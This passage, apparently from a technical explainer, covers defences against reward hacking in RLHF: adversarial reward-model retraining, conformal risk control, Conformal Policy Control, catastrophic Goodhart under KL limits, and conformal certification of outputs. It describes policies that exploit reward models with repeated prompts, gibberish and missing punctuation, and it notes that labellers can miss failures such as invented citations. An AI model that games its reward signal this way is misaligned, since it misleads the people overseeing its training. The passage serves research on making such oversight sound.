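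3. Pair each one with an above-average response from the reference policy, and mark the ordinary response as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.

No person labels the new pairs. The method assumes that a response which one model likes and another strongly dislikes is bad.

Checks by four human annotators mostly support that assumption for the responses this policy found. On 50 examples for each of three leading reward models, the annotators agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. The exploits were crude. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and another to text without punctuation.

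Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and real preference data, training kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, Adv-RM matched or beat ensembles that used the mean or subtracted the standard deviation. The best gold score during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which would not have revealed the improvement.

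Two rounds of adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar to each other.

After two rounds the adversarial policy could no longer find successful attacks, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped there. The new reward model therefore withstands this kind of search, but the search finds only responses on which two models disagree, so a response that both overrate never enters the training data. If the target model is right about an unusual response and the second model is wrong, the new pair also trains the reward model to penalize a good response. A developer could limit this by having people check a sample of the pairs in each round, which at 1,000 pairs is far cheaper than labelling a new preference dataset.

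## Limiting the policy with a calibrated risk bound

Pessimism lowers the reward where it is uncertain, but it does not restrict how far the policy can move to maximize the lowered reward. A developer can instead choose an acceptable rate of bad responses and use labelled outcomes to decide how far the policy may move from an older, acceptable one. This requires no estimate of the reward model's error. However, the developer is now using the labels to choose the policy, and the guarantees of ordinary and reweighted conformal intervals hold only for a policy chosen without those labels.

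### How choosing a policy breaks a valid test

Suppose a developer tolerates bad responses 10% of the time and accepts a policy if at most 19 of 200 labelled responses are bad. A policy with a true rate of 15% passes this test only 1.5% of the time. But if training produces 100 checkpoints, all with a true rate of 15%, and the developer tests each one on its own 200 responses, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes. Each test is as reliable as before, but any checkpoint the developer deploys is one that passed by mistake. Intervals around the measured rates also fail for the selected checkpoint, as intervals do for the response that best-of-n selects.

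Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, distinguish describing a fixed policy's risk from using that description to pick a policy. Their method extends conformal risk control, which calibrates a procedure that includes this choice.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control applies to any system with one adjustable setting $\lambda$, where higher values are meant to be safer. The developer chooses a loss between 0 and $B$ and a tolerance $\alpha$ for its average. With $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration example $i$, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$, which is the most aggressive setting, that satisfies

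$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_m(\lambda)+B}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $B$ stands for the unknown loss on the next example. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a short proof that the expected loss on that example is at most $\alpha$, provided that raising $\lambda$ never increases the loss:

1. Imagine knowing the new example's loss, and let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest setting at which the average of all $m+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$.
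2. If the examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most $\alpha$.
3. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with its maximum, which makes the condition harder to meet. The chosen setting is therefore at least as high as $\lambda^*$.
4. A higher setting cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most $\alpha$.

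Split conformal prediction is a special case where $\lambda$ is the interval's half-width and the loss is 1 for a miss. With 500 calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule allows 49 misses, so the half-width is again the 451st smallest error.

The last step of the proof fails for some natural losses. Suppose a developer deletes doubtful claims from an answer and measures the share of the remaining claims that are false. An answer has four claims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the most confident one is false. If the developer keeps all four, the loss is 25%. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.85 leaves only the false claim, so the loss rises to 100%. The 100 checkpoints are a more extreme case, because the developer can't learn anything about the next checkpoint from one checkpoint's test result.

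### When a safer setting can have a higher loss

Several papers from 2026 work out what happens without the assumption that higher settings are safer. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case much like the checkpoints, with one safe setting and many equally bad ones. They prove that with $g$ settings and $m$ independent labelled examples, the expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

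$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2g)}{2m}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2m\log(2g)}}$$

as long as the safest setting's true average loss is within the tolerance. For 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, this is 0.056 with 1,000 labels and 0.018 with 10,000. Doubling the number of settings barely changes it. To keep the expected loss within $\alpha$, a developer can run the method with a tolerance reduced by this amount. With 200 labels, however, the correction is 0.126, which is more than the whole tolerance of 0.1. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the standard rule really does exceed $\alpha$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log g/m}$, so a better proof could not remove the correction.

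The standard rule takes the most aggressive setting that passes, even if safer ones failed. Prinster and colleagues search in the opposite direction, starting from the safe end and stopping at the first failure. If the 100 bad checkpoints follow one safe policy, this search deploys a bad one only if the first of them passes its test by luck. The chance of that is 1.5%, compared with a 78% chance of deploying a bad checkpoint under the standard rule. They prove that the expected loss is at most $\alpha + K\epsilon$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the setting, and $\epsilon$ is how much the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration example replaces another.

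Angelopoulos bounds the excess by a similar measure of stability, the change in risk from removing one example from the data. For any bounded loss on a grid of settings, the excess shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. It shrinks as $1/m$ if the loss changes smoothly and its average crosses $\alpha$ only once, with a slope clearly different from zero.

Prinster and colleagues tested their search on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, using the share of false claims as the loss. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below every tolerance from 0.5% to 10%. The search also kept at least as many true claims as two established methods that allow for this kind of loss.

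### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

A response's quality does not depend on any setting, so to control a policy, the setting has to change which responses the policy writes. Prinster and colleagues start from two policies. The safe policy $\pi_0$ has an average loss within the tolerance. The optimized policy $\pi_t$ can come from any training method. The setting $\beta$ limits how much more probable than $\pi_0$ the combined policy can make a response:

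$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi_t(y \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\}}{\psi(\beta)}$$

where $\psi(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A very large $\beta$ leaves the optimized policy unchanged, and a very small one gives back the safe policy. An invented case with four possible responses shows the effect of $\beta = 2$.

| Response | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Likelihood ratio | After clipping | Combined policy |
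| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 20% | 28.6% |
| Detailed answer | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% | 42.9% |
| Long list | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 18% | 25.7% |
| Repeated slogans | 1% | 20% | 20 | 2% | 2.9% |

The clipped column sums to 70%, so $\psi$ is 0.7. Dividing the clipped column by $\psi$ gives the last column. Slogans are still 2.9 times as common as under the safe policy, because the limit on the ratio is $\beta/\psi$ instead of $\beta$.

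The full procedure is as follows:

1. Collect responses from the safe policy and label each one's loss, for example 1 if a careful reader finds it unacceptable and 0 otherwise.
2. For a small $\beta$, weight each labelled response by its probability under the combined policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it.
3. Find the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that a new response could have, and assume that the new response has this weight and the worst possible loss $B$.
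4. Compute the adjusted risk,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}$$

5. Raise $\beta$ in small steps, repeating the calculation, until the adjusted risk exceeds $\alpha$. Keep the last value that passed.
6. To answer a prompt, draw a response from the optimized policy and accept it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$. If it is rejected, draw again.

In the table, the last step always accepts plain and detailed answers, and it accepts lists 60% of the time and slogans 10% of the time. It accepts 70% of draws overall, so an answer takes 1.4 draws on average. The method requires no retraining, and developers can use the same two policies with different tolerances by changing $\beta$.

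Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the two policies barely overlap. If every response from the optimized policy is $e^{20}$ times as probable under it as under the safe policy, a sampler with $\beta = 4$ accepts about one draw in 120 million. The accepted responses would also be no safer, because clipping lowers all their probabilities by the same factor and dividing by $\psi$ restores the original probabilities. The weights in the risk calculation include $\psi$, so the adjusted risk would reflect this problem and the search would settle on a much smaller $\beta$.

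### How far 200 labels let a policy move

A simplified calculation for a single round shows how the limit depends on the labels. Suppose a developer has 200 labelled outcomes from the safe policy, the weights sum to 200, losses are 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose also that $\psi$ is close to 1, so the largest weight is about $\beta$. If $v$ of the outcomes are violations and all have the largest weight, the condition is

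$$\frac{v\beta+\beta}{200+\beta} \le 0.1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta \le \frac{20}{v+0.9}$$

| Violations among 200 outcomes | Largest $\beta$ that passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 1.0 |

The limit on $\beta$ depends on the violations' weights as well as their number. If the optimized policy had learned to avoid the kinds of response that caused the four violations, giving each a weight of 0.5, $\beta$ could reach 20 instead of about 4. The method therefore restrains a policy mainly when it moves towards failures that appear in the labels.

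Even with no violations, the limit of 22 is tight for reinforcement learning. Best-of-22 sampling has the same maximum likelihood ratio, and the limit keeps the KL divergence below 3.1 nats, or about 0.016 nats per token on a 200-token answer. A policy 10 nats away must make some response at least 22,000 times as probable, and allowing this would take about 200,000 labels with no violations. At 50 nats, it would take about 5 × 10²² labels, for the same reason that old labels lose almost all their value under reweighting. A stricter tolerance lowers the limit further, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ and no violations among 200 outcomes, $\beta$ can be at most 2.

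Moving the policy in stages takes far fewer labels. Prinster and colleagues allow the previous round's combined policy to replace the original safe policy in the ratio. If a developer labels 200 new outcomes per round and $\beta$ is always 4, the policy could in principle move 50 nats in 37 rounds, using 7,400 labels. To keep $\psi$ near 1, each round's training would have to stop close to the previous policy. Each new reference policy would also have to be acceptable itself, and small excesses over the tolerance could add up.

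The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a set with unusually few violations can lead to a violation rate above the tolerance. Suppose the safe policy's true violation rate is 1%, and the optimized policy raises the probability of every violation as far as $\beta$ allows. A set of 200 outcomes contains no violations 13% of the time. The developer would then set $\beta$ to 22, and the deployed policy's violation rate would be 22%, more than twice the tolerance. Other calibration sets lead to stricter limits, and the deployed policy's violation rate averaged over all sets is 9.2%.

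### The theorem and its approximations

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's expected loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration example replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $B$ is 1 and the average change is 3%, the bound is 12.7%. The theorem leaves $\epsilon$ to be estimated, and it may not be small when there are few violations. In the table above, going from four violations to three raises $\beta$ by 26%.

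The proof uses the fact that doubling $\beta$ can at most double or halve the probability of any response, whatever the two policies are. This limit follows from the policy's formula, so a developer does not have to assume anything about how quality varies between responses. That makes clipping more convenient than adjusting some other setting.

The theorem also requires the safe policy's true risk to be within the tolerance, so someone must either know this or choose a tolerance loose enough to make it credible. Every policy must also be able to produce the same responses, which a developer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one. The distribution of prompts must stay the same, and the probability of each response under each policy must be computable.

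The practical version is approximate. When the labels come from several rounds, the exact weights are impractical to compute, so Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture. They estimate $\psi$ from samples and replace the true maximum weight with the largest weight among sampled responses, which may be lower. The theorem assumes exact weights, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments.

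### Experiments with policy control

The most relevant experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to write sequences of 32 tokens. A synthetic function that mimics protein design scored the sequences and rejected as infeasible those that broke its rules. Prinster and colleagues trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then trained it further with DPO after each round of feedback. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without control, but stayed close to the chosen tolerance with it, while the scores continued to improve.

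Some of the controlled policies also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. This happened at tolerances above 0.6, which allow most sequences to be infeasible. That may suit a laboratory search where a failed candidate wastes one test, but it would hardly suit an assistant that answers the public.

In another experiment, a model selected which examples to label next in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Policy control kept violations at the tolerance of 20% while the model's test error fell, sometimes below the error without control. In a two-dimensional search problem with a tolerance of 40%, the controlled search kept violations well below the tolerance, whereas a standard method for constrained search exceeded it at all three sampling temperatures tried.

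None of these experiments limited a language policy trained on a reward model of human preferences. The experiment on medical questions filtered a fixed model's answers, and a program determined both the score and the violations in the sequence experiment. Long responses would also produce far more extreme likelihood ratios than 32-token sequences.

### Why limit the ratio instead of the KL divergence

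Most RLHF training already limits the KL divergence. Limiting the likelihood ratio to $r$ also keeps the KL divergence below $\log r$, but a KL limit does not bound the ratio, because the KL divergence averages over responses and a few of them can have enormous ratios. A proxy reward is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. For such a reward, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

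The construction uses a high score $t$ and makes responses that score above it more common, but still rare. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ under the reference policy, and exceeds $t$ with probability $10/t$ under the new policy.

| Score $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance after | Likelihood ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 10⁵ | 1.06 |
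| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 from an initial 1.5, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were slightly larger, the gain would grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero, so the whole gain in proxy reward comes from error.

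A ratio limit rules out every row of the table. With a limit of 22, the average proxy reward in this example could not exceed 22 × 1.5 = 33. A one-in-a-billion response could become at most 22 times as common, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats would allow it to make up about half of the policy's output. The policies in the table are examples of what a KL limit permits, and ordinary training would not necessarily find them.

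In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models had heavy tails. They used two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score random token sequences, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward about 1.9 points above average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only 0.02.

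The light-tailed scores of the two reward models suggested that reward models of the time were not prone to catastrophic Goodhart. But the scores combine quality and error, so their light tails are only indirect evidence about the errors, and two models are a small sample. Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality, as when optimizing a policy for high scores activates features that people dislike. A KL limit does not guarantee protection against such errors, even if their tails are light.

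### Certifying outputs instead of the policy

A developer can also leave the policy alone and control which of its outputs people use. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select outputs from a fixed model so that, on average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the selected ones are bad:

1. Label a set of outputs as good or bad by comparing them with expert answers.
2. Train a small predictor of these labels on part of the set, using features such as how similar 20 answers to the same prompt are. Keep the rest for calibration.
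3. For each new output, count the bad calibration outputs that the predictor rates at least as highly. Add one, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. The result is the output's p-value.
4. Find the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the $N$ new outputs have p-values of at most $\alpha k/N$. Certify those outputs, and send the rest to a person.

For example, suppose there are 199 calibration outputs, and the predictor rates three bad ones at least as highly as a new output. The new output's p-value is 4/200 = 0.02. With 500 new outputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method certifies those with a p-value of 0.02 or less if there are at least 100 of them.

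The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, provided that the calibration set contains the same hacks as the new outputs. With a poor predictor, the method certifies fewer outputs and is less useful. For example, if 30 of the 199 calibration outputs were hacks with the highest predicted quality, every new output would have a p-value of at least 31/200, or 0.155, and the method would certify nothing at $\alpha = 0.1$.

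Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and on reports about chest X-rays. In both tasks, the share of bad outputs among those certified stayed within the tolerance, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough for useful selection. At a tolerance of 5%, the method certified about half the correct trivia answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but almost none from a weaker model. Selecting answers by the language model's own stated confidence let through too many errors and found fewer correct answers. The definition of a good answer was crude, however, because a trivia answer only had to share enough wording with a reference answer.

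Certification still requires exchangeability, so the labelled outputs must come from the current policy and selection rule. But unlike policy control, certification works no matter how far the policy has moved.

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces risky decisions instead of withholding them. The method keeps an existing policy's decision unless switching to a fallback would reduce the predicted risk by more than a threshold set using labelled data. For example, a developer could fall back on a human answer whenever an optimized policy's response looks risky. If the fallback never violates the constraint, raising the threshold can only increase the loss, so the ordinary guarantee holds exactly. With an imperfect fallback, the excess risk is of order $\log m/m$ under regularity conditions. In tests on COVID-19 X-rays, on choosing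 a language model's reasoning mode and on synthetic data, the method met or nearly met the risk limits and changed fewer of the original decisions than switching at random would have.

### Failures the labels have to show

All of these methods count labelled failures, so they miss any failure that labellers do not recognize. Suppose 4% of the safe policy's answers contain an invented citation and labellers never check citations. If the 200 outcomes contain no other faults, the developer records no violations and sets $\beta$ to 22, so invented citations could appear in up to 88% of answers. Certification would also count these answers as good, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not help.

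Habits that are already common are especially hard to limit this way. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, lists became about six times as common, well within a limit of 22. To prevent this increase, labellers would have to mark unnecessary lists as violations in the safe policy's responses, where such lists are still infrequent and seem harmless.

Rare failures are easier to limit, even when they are absent from the labelled outcomes. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has an 82% chance of being absent from 200 labelled outcomes, and a developer would need about 3,000 outcomes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But with a ratio limit of 22, it can occur in at most 2.2% of the limited policy's responses. Certification does not limit how common the failure becomes in a later policy.
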